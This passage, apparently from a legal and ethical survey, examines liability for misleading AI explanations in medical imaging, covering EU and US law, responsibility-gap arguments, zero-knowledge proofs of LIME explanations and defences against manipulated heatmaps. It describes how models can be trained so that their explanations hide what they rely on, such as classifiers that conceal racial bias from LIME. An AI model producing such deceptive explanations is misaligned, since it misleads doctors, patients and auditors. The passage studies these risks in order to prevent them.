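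If the heatmap was merely unstable, the outcome may depend on the manual. Researchers have published evidence of unstable heatmaps since 2017, so a maker that presented its heatmaps as reliable confirmation could be liable for failing to warn. American makers normally owe warnings about such devices to the doctor, not the patient. If the maker did warn in the manual that heatmaps can change between nearly identical scans, it has a better defence, and the radiologist's reliance on the heatmap looks less reasonable. But he may still have acted as most radiologists would, in which case Ruth could lose against every defendant even though the label was wrong.

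She may not be able to tell which version happened. Buiten and colleagues point out that courts need to know both how the system reached its decision and what explanation the user received at the time. If the hospital stored the scan and the label but not the heatmap, nobody can show what the radiologist saw. Running the classifier again may not help, because an unstable explanation method could produce a different heatmap and make it look as if an honest hospital had altered the scan.

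### When federal law blocks a claim against the maker

A maker may argue that FDA review protects it from the claim. Under a doctrine called preemption, federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that differ from or add to the federal ones, and a jury's verdict can count as such a requirement. This defense protects only the maker, so Ruth can still sue the radiologist and the hospital for their own negligence.

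Preemption depends on how the device reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court applied the bar to devices with premarket approval, the FDA's strictest form of review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device cleared through the 510(k) route, because that review was mainly a test of equivalence to an older device. Most AI devices were cleared this way, so preemption would usually not stop Ruth's claim. Makers can still argue that a specific federal rule for their type of device displaces state law.

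If Ruth's classifier did have premarket approval, she would have to show that the maker broke a federal requirement and that state law imposes the same duty. This could be difficult for a claim about the heatmap. The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices does not call for testing whether heatmaps are faithful, so there may be no relevant federal requirement.

Preemption also limits Ruth's claims if the maker showed the FDA the same misleading heatmaps. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that patients cannot sue a company under state law for defrauding the FDA. Ruth would have to base her claim on how the maker misled doctors or designed the product, because only the government could pursue the maker for deceiving the agency.

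### What changes under the new European directive

In Europe, Ruth could sue the maker under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. According to the law's recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product substantially modified by a software update counts as new from the date of the change, so an older classifier could come under the new rules after such an update.

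The directive settles several points that are uncertain or harder for Ruth in America:

- Software is a product, including software that runs in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.
- A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its presentation, its foreseeable use and any safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements.
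- If a third party's act and a defect together cause the harm, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation.
- A court must order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it holds once the claimant has shown that her claim is plausible. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
- If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

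Ruth still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, unless a presumption applies. One that seems to fit her case applies if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. She then only has to show that the defect or its causal link to the damage is likely, whichever she cannot prove. The court must presume it, but the maker may rebut the presumption. The recitals list machine learning and innovative medical devices as sources of such difficulty. Under them, a claimant need not explain how the AI system's characteristics make her case harder to prove.

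Ruth would still have difficulty proving that the heatmap caused the harm. The maker could use the *JAMA* trial to argue that an accurate heatmap would probably have changed nothing. She is again better off basing her claim on the faulty classifier. A court presumes the causal link if the damage is typical of the defect, and a late diagnosis is a typical result of a classifier that calls cancers benign.

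Wei and colleagues raise the different objection that a missed lesion may show poor performance rather than a lack of safety. The directive partly addresses this by requiring courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as the smoke alarm in the recitals, failed to do so. A cancer classifier has a similar purpose, but even a good one will miss some cancers, so a single miss would not prove a defect. Evidence that the classifier relied on the strip of text would be much stronger.

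### The four versions under the directive

Ruth does not need to prove the maker's intent, because a misleading heatmap can make the product defective whether it was shaped to hide a fault or misleads by accident. American claims for defective design or negligence don't require proof of intent either. The directive adds a presumption for technically difficult cases, which can spare her from fully proving the defect or the causal link. Intent might still matter for criminal charges or for claims under national law.

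If the maker trained the model to produce reassuring heatmaps, Ruth can ask for its training records and test results. Under the recitals, a company may have to compile new documents from the evidence it holds, and a court can require it to present them in an understandable form. But she must first make her claim plausible, and how specific her request must be depends on national law. Disclosure will not reveal a discarded heatmap method if the maker kept no record of it. It is unclear whether a court would treat missing records as a failure to disclose, since the duty covers only evidence the defendant has.

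Under the directive, the maker owes Ruth no less because the radiologist, a third party, should have checked. The maker may still be able to recover some of the money from him under national law. In America, a jury might divide responsibility between them, as the Florida jury did between Tesla and McGee, and in some states each defendant pays only its own share. Wei and colleagues' claim that explanations shift responsibility to doctors is therefore weaker in Europe when the product is defective, at least as far as the patient is concerned.

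If an outsider altered the scan, the result depends on whether he exploited a defect. According to the recitals, a manufacturer remains fully liable when a third party exploits a vulnerability that makes its product less safe than people are entitled to expect. Ruth could argue that a classifier should check whether a scan has changed since it left the scanner. A court might disagree if such checks are not standard practice. If the intruder got in through a flaw in the archive software, that software's manufacturer could be liable instead. If he used a password that a hospital employee had left on a desk, there may be no defective product.

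Liability for the faulty viewer update depends on who controlled it. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect came from software within its control, including updates that it supplied or consented to. Under the recitals, merely making it possible to connect another company's software does not count as consent. So the maker is liable for its own faulty update, but probably not for a viewer that the hospital chose and connected on its own. In that case Ruth could sue the viewer's manufacturer.

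The hospital could count as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the classifier outside the maker's control and then put it into service. A change is substantial if product safety rules define it that way. Where those rules set no threshold, the change must both alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's risk assessment did not foresee and create or increase a hazard. Rewriting the heatmap software might meet this test, but installing a routine viewer update probably would not.

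If the heatmap was unstable rather than manipulated, the maker might argue that nobody could have discovered the problem when it sold the product. The directive allows this defence, but the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the company knew. Published studies of unstable heatmaps make the defence weak. A warning in the manual may not protect the maker from liability, because under the directive's recitals warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. But the maker could argue that a rough heatmap was never defective if it was presented honestly as a rough guide.

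### National laws and the claims that the directive leaves out

EU countries have to turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, another twelve countries had drafts, and seven had taken only first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Patients generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so if Ruth's country is late, she may have to rely on the old rules, which courts would read as far as possible in line with the new ones.

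National laws will also differ. Finland does not allow the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make the presumption for technically difficult cases easier to trigger. Reed Smith notes that the directive does not expressly allow countries to vary the threshold for triggering it, so courts may have to decide whether they can.

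The directive does not cover the negligence of a radiologist or a hospital, so Ruth's claims against them depend on national law. Wei and colleagues explain that European patients can often sue a hospital for breach of contract, and that in such cases the law typically presumes fault unless the hospital proves it was diligent. France and Italy compensate for a lost chance of recovery, as many American states do. German law presumes causation if a practitioner made a gross error that was likely to cause the injury. That rule might apply to a hospital that had ignored visibly misplaced heatmaps for months, but it would not apply to a single reasonable misjudgment.

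The EU had planned to make such claims easier with a separate AI Liability Directive. In *On the Legal Aspects of Responsible AI*, Onitiu, Yazdanpanah and colleagues discuss the proposal through the example of an AI that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. Courts could have presumed that a maker's or professional user's breach of certain duties, such as those on human oversight, caused the AI's harmful output. They would also have presumed that a defendant who ignored an order to disclose evidence had breached its duty of care. But Onitiu and colleagues doubted that the proposal would clearly help a patient whose doctor had relied too much on an opaque system.

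The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The withdrawal makes little difference to Ruth's claim against the maker, because the product liability directive gives her similar help with evidence. It matters more if the hospital or the radiologist was at fault, since she gets no EU-wide presumption against them. She may therefore again have a reason to sue the party against whom the evidence rules help her most, which in Europe could be the maker.

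That would be a change from the past. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases in 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016, a low number they attribute partly to the cost of litigation. The new rules on evidence should reduce some of that cost, but Ruth will still need an expert who can examine a neural network.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, could strengthen Ruth's claim. Under the product liability directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. According to the recitals, this includes a product that lacks the legally required means to log its operation. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires automatic logs, instructions that help users interpret the output, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy,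 robustness and cybersecurity. Hospitals that use such a system must follow its instructions and have competent people oversee it.

These duties do not yet apply to a classifier like the one in Ruth's case. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, says the high-risk rules will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. COBALT, a law firm, lists medical devices under the later date. For almost 20 months, patients will be able to sue under the new liability rules but not rely on the AI Act's logging duty, although they can still rely on breaches of existing medical device law.

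The duty could also change before it applies. The amending regulation lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements for certain products if other EU safety law protects people equally well. It also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which decides whether some AI systems inside products are high-risk. The narrower definition probably won't affect a diagnostic classifier, because the classifier is itself a medical device, not just a component of one.

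Even when the logging duty applies, the evidence Ruth needs may not be preserved. The Act does not specifically require anyone to store the heatmap that a doctor saw. It requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and for a period that suits the system's purpose. Ruth's cancer was found after fourteen months. She could argue that six months is too short for a tool used to detect slow-growing disease, but a hospital that had deleted its logs after a year could argue that it had kept them long enough.

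Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but it would not help her. It covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that are made using high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those for recruitment and credit scoring. It does not cover most medical AI, which is high-risk for a different reason, namely that EU product law already regulates it as a medical device. Annex III does list some medical systems, such as those that sort emergency patients by urgency. European data protection law also gives people a right to information about the logic of automated decisions, but generally only if the decision was based solely on automated processing. That rule probably doesn't apply to Ruth's case, because a radiologist makes the final decision.

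Someone injured by a self-driving car cannot use Article 86 either. COBALT lists vehicles among the products with the August 2028 date, but EU vehicle approval law is in Section B of the Act's Annex I, and most of the Act does not apply to products covered by the laws in that section. According to the amending regulation, these products follow their own sector's rules, which will eventually include requirements matching the AI Act's. An injured passenger or pedestrian who wants to know why the car did not stop would therefore have to seek the evidence in court. If the manufacturer fails to hand it over, the court may presume that the car was defective.

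## Whether an explanation makes the doctor or driver responsible

A court can order compensation without deciding whether anyone deserves blame, so Ruth could win her case against the maker under the European rules and still not know whether her radiologist did anything wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether explanations help answer that question. Some think a doctor who follows an AI's recommendation is often responsible for the result only if she had an explanation of the recommendation. Others worry that explanations make the wrong people look responsible.

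### How a learning machine can leave nobody to blame

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the ordinary rule that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine's manual gives the operator this control by describing how the machine will behave. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

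A machine that learns upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. It then drives into a hole. The operator did not steer it there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle was using experience gathered on Mars. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control to be fairly blamed. He thinks good test results don't change this, because knowing that 97% of lifts run almost optimally doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't strand someone.

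Matthias also rejects the solution of having an expert check every result. He discusses a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images and is meant for places without an experienced pathologist. He argues that if an expert were available to check each diagnosis, nobody would need the machine.

This objection is weaker in a hospital like Ruth's, where a radiologist also reads the scan. Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning after they are sold. A maker that freezes its classifier before sale can at least test the version that doctors will use.

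### The argument that responsibility requires an explanation

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue that a human decision-maker can often close the gap if she gets the right kind of explanation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When an AI-supported decision wrongs someone and the stakes are high, there should be a person who can fairly be blamed for it.
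2. If the decision is fully automated, there is often no such person.
3. So a human should often make the final decision, with the AI only giving a recommendation.
4. A person is responsible for a decision only if she is in a position to know what she is doing, including what makes it wrong.
5. Without an explanation of the recommendation, she often isn't in that position.
6. So she often needs an explanation, preferably one that gives the AI's reasons.

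In Baum and colleagues' main example, a manager named Herbert uses an AI to help him choose between job applicants. The AI is biased against one of them, a Black woman named April. They give two reasons for wanting somebody to blame if she is unfairly rejected. The prospect of blame makes people like Herbert more careful, and April should be able to demand an apology. They contrast her with Berta, who has nobody to blame because she was harmed by a natural disaster and not by a system that people built and used.

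The second premise depends partly on the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contributed to a result. The developers may also have been unable to foresee an error that occurs only in a rare combination of circumstances. They may even have built the best possible system, with a few errors that nobody could remove.

For the fourth premise, Baum and colleagues imagine a woman who turns on a light and, because of an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes her neighbour. She is responsible for flicking the switch but not for the electrocution. Similarly, Herbert may know he is rejecting April but be unable to know he is discriminating against her.

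The fifth premise matters most when Herbert and the AI disagree. Suppose he ranks April among the top three applicants and the AI doesn't. His reasons are good but not conclusive, and a trustworthy organisation has certified the AI as reliable. The AI may be biased, or it may have detected that people with April's qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so whatever he decides is arbitrary. Baum and colleagues answer the objection that such disagreements are rare by arguing that an AI that always agreed with Herbert would be no use to him.

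Herbert could avoid an arbitrary choice by following whoever has been right more often. Baum and colleagues accept this where the records clearly differ, but point out that in hiring it is hard to know who was right. In medicine, a biopsy or a later scan often settles the matter, so their fifth premise is less secure there. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant but defers to an AI that has a better record than his and classifies it as benign with high confidence. The patient dies. The radiologist's decision is wrong but not arbitrary, even though he never learns why the AI disagreed with him.

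The last premise supports using explanations that give reasons, because these show Herbert what he and the AI disagree about. They may disagree about a fact, such as how much experience April has, or about how much a fact should count. In one version of the example, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The AI treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree and as evidence against April's integrity. A counterfactual explanation, that the AI would have recommended April if there had been no bribe, doesn't distinguish between these two reasons. Similarly, a heatmap that colours a nodule doesn't show whether the classifier responded to its calcium, edge or size.

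Baum and colleagues accept simplified explanations and suggest that methods like LIME could be a starting point, but they require an explanation to cite information that contributed to the recommendation. Their argument therefore doesn't cover unfaithful explanations, such as sentences from a driving model that plans nearly the same path when those sentences are removed.

Baum and colleagues also make an exception for self-driving cars, because a driver may have no time to take in an explanation and act on it. If automated cars prove clearly safer than human drivers, they think it may be acceptable to leave the responsibility gap open. An explanation that appears two seconds before a crash can hardly make the driver responsible for failing to prevent it. The driver can still be responsible for an earlier choice, as George McGee was for bending down to find his phone.

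### The argument that explanations misplace blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that post-hoc explanations can hide who is responsible. People often blame others for acting on bad reasons, so a system that appears to give reasons may seem blameworthy, which draws attention away from its developers. Explanations can also give the people affected by a decision a false sense of understanding and control. A rejected loan applicant who learns that she has too little collateral may think she knows how to succeed next time, even if she has no way of getting more collateral.

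Designers decide what goes into an explanation, so they could exploit both effects to avoid blame. Lima and colleagues add that a system's users may take on its designers' responsibility because the users are closer to the harm. In medicine, shifting blame to doctors seems a bigger danger than shifting it to patients, who seldom see the explanation. Wei and colleagues point out that makers also have a legal incentive to shift responsibility to doctors.

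The evidence for this argument is mostly indirect. Lima and colleagues cite studies in which people blamed AI systems for harm whether or not the systems gave explanations, and others in which people trusted explanations too much. Explanations would plausibly increase the blame, but that is an inference from these studies.

Baum and colleagues ask when a person is responsible, while Lima and colleagues largely ask who will seem responsible, so both arguments can be right. A doctor who saw a misleading heatmap may not have known enough to be responsible, but a jury may think she did because she had an explanation. The two groups differ more on what makers should build. Lima and colleagues want makers to prefer systems that people can understand directly over those that need post-hoc explanations, and want binding regulation to stop designers escaping responsibility.

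Even a faithful explanation could make someone responsible for an error that it did little to prevent. In the *JAMA* trial, some clinicians accepted a false pneumonia score although the heatmap highlighted bones. By Baum and colleagues' standard, they could be responsible for the error, because the heatmap arguably put them in a position to know that something was wrong. But most participants didn't know that AI could be systematically biased. Baum and colleagues accept that such ignorance may excuse a decision-maker, and that the blame may then belong to whoever should have prepared that person for the job.

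### The person nearest to the accident

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studies people who take the blame for systems they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

In two of her examples, operators had misleading information about what a machine was doing. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps because they thought the system had too much water. No gauge directly measured the water level they needed to know, so they relied on the level in a tank, which stayed full. Early news reports blamed human error. In 2009, the pilots of Air France Flight 447 let the plane stall over the Atlantic. Its angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading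 and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died, and American news outlets focused on the pilots' mistakes.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. Its display indicated that it had not delivered a dose, so technicians gave another. The press blamed the computer, not the technicians. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. Also, by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. A doctor with a manipulated heatmap is in much the same position as these technicians, but people will see her that way only if somebody discovers the manipulation in time.

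Elish and Baum and colleagues both discuss the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Baum and colleagues consider the backup driver the most obvious candidate for responsibility, though not the only one. Elish is more concerned that the driver would become a moral crumple zone. The software had misidentified the pedestrian, the car's automatic braking was off, and people are bad at suddenly taking over from a machine they have been monitoring. But police said the driver had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

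If the police were right, the driver deserved some of the blame, but not necessarily more than the company. Putting a human in charge of the final decision makes it easier to find someone to blame, which Baum and colleagues count among its advantages, but it also makes it easier to overlook anyone else who may be responsible.

### When somebody has manipulated the explanation

Baum and colleagues' argument has clear implications for deliberately altered explanations, although they do not apply it to them. Suppose Ruth's radiologist had suspected cancer and the classifier disagreed. He sees colour over the calcium in the nodule, decides he gave this harmless feature too little weight, and changes his mind. If the heatmap had shown him the strip of text, he might have kept to his own judgment. Comparing his reasons with the classifier's apparent reasons, as Baum and colleagues recommend, leads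 him to a worse decision.

The doctor has an excuse, because he wasn't in a position to know that the classifier was relying on the strip. His excuse is arguably better than that of a doctor who gets no explanation. Lang and colleagues argue that people who knowingly adopt an opaque system accept a kind of blindness, which gives them a moral reason to take on some responsibility for its errors. A doctor shown a false heatmap doesn't know he is blind in this way.

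The radiologist is excused only for missing what the heatmap hid, so he is still partly to blame if he overlooked other warning signs. Likewise, a driver who relied on a sentence wrongly stating that the car would yield to a cyclist would have an excuse for braking late, but not for ignoring a cyclist she could see getting closer.

If investigators find the person who altered the explanation, that person is to blame and there is no responsibility gap. Königs (2022) argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that a machine's autonomy doesn't excuse human carelessness or malice. In his example, an engineer sends out a new autonomous vehicle without trying to reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. She is responsible even though she couldn't predict what it would do. Someone who deliberately falsifies an explanation has even less of an excuse. This doesn't clear the radiologist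 if he was careless too, since two people can both be fully to blame for the same harm.

A company that misleads doctors can be harder to blame than an individual. One engineer may change the training to make heatmaps look tidier, and a manager may set a target for doctors' satisfaction, without anyone checking whether the heatmaps are still accurate. Baum and colleagues warn that companies can use this complexity to avoid blame. Still, people sometimes hold a whole company responsible. The Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!* gives the example of Volkswagen and Audi, which paid large fines in 2018 after admitting supervisory failures in the emissions scandal. Matthias now thinks that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, according to The Irish Times (2023).

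### When nobody can trace the alteration

Investigators may be able to show that someone altered Ruth's scan but not who did it. Someone is still to blame in that case. Baum and colleagues separate this difficulty of finding out who is responsible from the question of whether anyone is.

Ruth has nobody to demand an apology from, much as if there were no culprit. But there is one, and better records might have identified them. Königs wouldn't call this case a responsibility gap, since he reserves the term for cases where the system's autonomy leaves nobody responsible. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the current concept is defective and should be split into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

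Heatmaps can shift through noise or routine processing as well as tampering, so investigators often won't know whether anyone altered the scan. The radiologist is probably most likely to become a moral crumple zone in this situation, because his name is on the report and everyone else's part in the error is uncertain.

### When nobody was at fault

There may be a real responsibility gap when an explanation misleads someone and nobody is at fault, but this probably happens less often than it seems. A maker that sells an unstable heatmap method without testing it or warning doctors is careless, so by Königs's argument there is no gap. Even Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts that learn without properly describing their dangers in the manual. A gap remains if the maker tested the heatmaps and gave a proper warning, the hospital followed the instructions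 and the scan was read competently, but the heatmap still misled the doctor in a way nobody could have foreseen.

Some philosophers deny that anything is missing even then. Lang and colleagues describe a version of this view that appeals to accepted standards. A factory may be allowed to deliver a batch in which 2.5% of the goods are defective, so perhaps an AI that misdiagnoses 2.5% of patients is good enough too. On this view, if the AI meets the standard, nobody has done wrong and there is no blame to assign. Lang and colleagues object that this assumes meeting the standard is morally sufficient.

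In another version, whoever chose to use the machine is responsible. *Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) reports Daniel Tigard's comparison with pet owners, who are responsible for the damage their pets do even if they couldn't control or foresee it. The comparison works better for compensation than for blame, because an owner who took every precaution may have to pay for a broken vase without deserving blame. Königs likewise separates blame from a moral duty to compensate. He also doubts that responsibility gaps would be much of a problem if they existed.

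Drugs are perhaps a better comparison for a misleading heatmap. When a patient dies from a rare reaction to a carefully tested drug, most people call it a misfortune and don't look for someone to blame. The maker of a carefully tested heatmap seems to deserve no more resentment than the maker of the drug. But the heatmap also gave a false reason for a patient's diagnosis, which the doctor may have passed on to the patient, so somebody should correct it even if the mistake was no one's fault.

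Lang and colleagues think opaque medical AI can leave four duties unfilled: explaining the result to the patient, anticipating errors, answering for past harm and preventing a repeat. They want the people involved to take on these duties voluntarily. Clinicians and hospitals would explain the results and answer for the harm, while developers and their companies would anticipate and correct errors. Their proposal draws on Maximilian Kiener's argument, in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, that people can take on responsibility by declaring that they do. Lang and colleagues think that refusing would be wrong, but that someone who refused wouldn't be blameworthy. Bleher and Braun also prefer to organise responsibility in advance. They think that clinical AI spreads responsibility across doctors, hospitals and developers, and that a gap appears only if people manage this badly.

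Sharing responsibility makes sense after an honest accident, such as when an unstable heatmap misleads a competent doctor. It is riskier when somebody may have manipulated the explanation. Lang and colleagues suggest that the radiologist apologise for having failed the patient. If he does so before anyone has examined the scan, he may be taking the blame for someone else's deception. A maker that had shaped its heatmaps to hide a fault could offer to "share" responsibility that was mostly its own. The hospital can immediately tell the patient what it knows and help with her costs, but it should not assign blame until someone has compared the scan and the heatmap with the original records.

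## Proofs, audits and other safeguards against manipulated explanations

Comparing a heatmap with the original records can show that someone changed a file, but not that the heatmap came from the model that made the diagnosis. Makers usually keep their models secret, so a doctor or an investigator has to trust the maker on this point. Cryptography can let them check some of the maker's claims without seeing the model.

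### Proving that an explanation came from a secret model

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) designed *ExpProof* for cases such as when a bank refuses a loan and gives the applicant a LIME explanation. The bank could use one model for decisions and another for explanations, switch models after an audit, or choose LIME settings that make a discriminatory refusal look harmless. ExpProof blocks these manipulations with a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof.

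The bank publishes a commitment to its model, which is a short string of characters computed from the model's adjustable numbers. Nobody can work back from the string to the model, and the bank can't later produce a different model that fits the same string.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) gives the example of a citizen who could prove that she qualifies for an income-dependent benefit without telling the benefits office what she earns. She can always convince the office if her statement is true, but has only a negligible chance of doing so if it is false.

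In the bank's case, the private information is the model. The statement is that LIME, run on the committed model with the agreed settings, gives this explanation for this applicant. The process has six steps:

1. The bank commits to its model before it receives any applications. It also commits to a secret random number. The network's layout is public, and the LIME settings are either public or part of the commitment.
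2. The applicant sends her details and a random number of her own.
3. The bank's software adds the two random numbers and uses the result to generate altered copies of her record. Neither side can choose the copies.
4. The model makes a decision for each copy, and LIME fits a weighted sum to those decisions. The features with the largest weights become the explanation.
5. The bank sends the applicant its decision, the explanation and a proof that it computed the explanation correctly.
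6. The applicant's computer checks the proof against the published commitment.

Proving every operation in LIME would be very slow, so Yadav and colleagues use a shortcut for the fitting in step 4. LIME looks for the weights w that make this quantity as small as possible:

l(w) = Σ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·zᵢ)² + ‖w‖₁

Here zᵢ is an altered copy, f(zᵢ) is the model's output for it, and πᵢ gives more importance to copies close to the original. The last term favours explanations that use few features. The bank supplies a second number, g, rather than proving how it searched for the weights. By construction, g can't be higher than the lowest possible value of l. If l(w) is 5.02 and g is 5.00, no other weights could lower l by more than 0.02.

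The researchers tested ExpProof on three datasets about income and credit, with 14 to 23 features per person. Their neural networks had two layers of 16 units and roughly 550 to 700 adjustable numbers. They also tested random forests, each combining the votes of five or six decision trees. LIME used 300 altered copies. For the neural networks, a server with 64 processors took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof. The proof was 13 kilobytes and took about 0.12 seconds to check. The proof software required rounding the networks' numbers to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

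BorderLIME, a variant of LIME, handles applicants far from the line between approval and refusal. The altered copies of such an applicant's record may all get the same decision, which leaves LIME with no difference to explain. BorderLIME first looks for a nearby record with the opposite decision, then explains the model's behaviour there. In the tests, its explanations were at least as faithful as LIME's, but a proof took 4.85 minutes instead of 1.17.

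Medical image classifiers are thousands of times larger than these networks. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) reports that the same proof software took about 15 seconds to prove one prediction by a small image network that detects deepfakes. At that rate, proving the 300 predictions behind a single LIME explanation would take 75 minutes, although the researchers expect better engineering to make proofs about ten times faster. Grad-CAM needs only one prediction and some gradients, so proving a Grad-CAM heatmap might be much faster, but none of these studies tried it.

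Proofs of predictions are improving. In *ZKTorch*, Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) produced them on a single server for every model in an industry benchmark for edge devices (hardware outside large data centres). They note that older general-purpose methods could take hundreds of hours to prove a single output from a language model with seven billion adjustable numbers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of tools for governing AI, still classes such proofs as needing research and development, and found that none of the four vendors it examined sold them. Its main concern is how demanding the proofs are for the largest models, so its assessment may be too pessimistic for a smaller model such as a hospital's classifier.

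### What a valid proof leaves open

A maker could commit to a bad model, run LIME on it honestly and issue a valid proof. The classifiers that Slack and colleagues built would pass, even though they decided by race on real cases and ignored it on LIME's artificial ones. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof can't stop a maker from training a model so that its explanations look harmless. They suggest adding a proof of how the maker trained the model, but somebody would still have to judge whether the training was acceptable.

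The commitment stops the maker from changing LIME's settings to suit an awkward case, but the maker can still try 20 settings beforehand and commit to the one that gives the most reassuring explanations. LIME can also describe a model poorly when the maker runs it correctly, because a weighted sum may be too simple to imitate the model even over a small area.

ExpProof also doesn't check that the input is genuine. This matters little for a loan, because the applicant supplies her own details and knows whether they are right. But if an intruder had altered Ruth's scan before it reached the classifier, the proof would correctly certify the explanation of the altered scan. The scanner would have to digitally sign each image for such changes to be detected.

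ExpProof therefore protects people against a fairly narrow kind of fraud, in which the maker invents an explanation or takes it from another model. But that fraud is easy to commit, and a patient or loan applicant has almost no other way to detect it.

### Making heatmaps harder to move

Smoothing protects against small alterations to an image. SmoothGrad, the best-known version, adds random noise to many copies of the image, makes a gradient heatmap for each copy and averages the results.

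The model with two pixels, whose output was max(10a, 10b), shows why this helps. When b rose from 0.99 to 1.01 and a stayed at 1.00, the gradient for a fell from 10 to 0. If SmoothGrad adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each pixel, a is brighter than b in about 53% of the noisy copies before the change and 47% after it, so the average gradient for a falls only from 5.3 to 4.7.

A few extreme copies can distort an average, so Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, estimate the median score for each pixel instead. In one example, an attacker had altered a photograph of an abacus so that the heatmap was no longer related to the abacus, and their method recovered a plausible heatmap. They report that the method also helps against attackers who know about the defence.

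Smoothing requires the software to compute many heatmaps instead of one, but the result describes the model's average behaviour on similar images rather than its behaviour on the patient's actual scan. Sarpong and Commey note that more noise makes a heatmap steadier but less specific to the image. Gan and colleagues found that their method slightly affected faithfulness on the original images.

Robust training changes the model instead. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, add a penalty to the usual training error l, so that training minimises

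l(x) + λ × max d[S(x̃), S(x)].

S(x) is the heatmap for image x, x̃ is any slightly altered version of the image, d measures how much the heatmaps of the two images differ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. For each training image, the software looks for the alteration that changes the heatmap most, then adjusts the model so that the heatmap changes less. The researchers tested this on five standard image collections, including handwritten digits and traffic signs but no medical images. The heatmaps were harder to change than those from earlier training methods on the two simplest collections, and about equally hard to change on the other three.

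Neither approach gives a firm guarantee. The open problems Sarpong and Commey list include proving a tight limit on how much a heatmap can change for a given change in the image.

Robust training could even help a dishonest maker. Ivankay and colleagues let developers supply the heatmaps that they want the model to match, which is useful if experts have marked where the disease is. A dishonest maker could instead supply heatmaps that always highlight the lungs. These would be very stable but wouldn't show what the model had used. Piland and colleagues' repair to Grad-CAM targets dishonest makers, but it didn't help on the newest network they tested. Training driving models to give reasons that match their paths has a similar weakness, because a model can learn to give matching reasons without using them to choose its path.

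### How much data an outside audit needs

Patients' groups or regulators might pool the decisions and explanations that people have received and check whether they are consistent. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many cases this would take if the auditors had no other access to the model.

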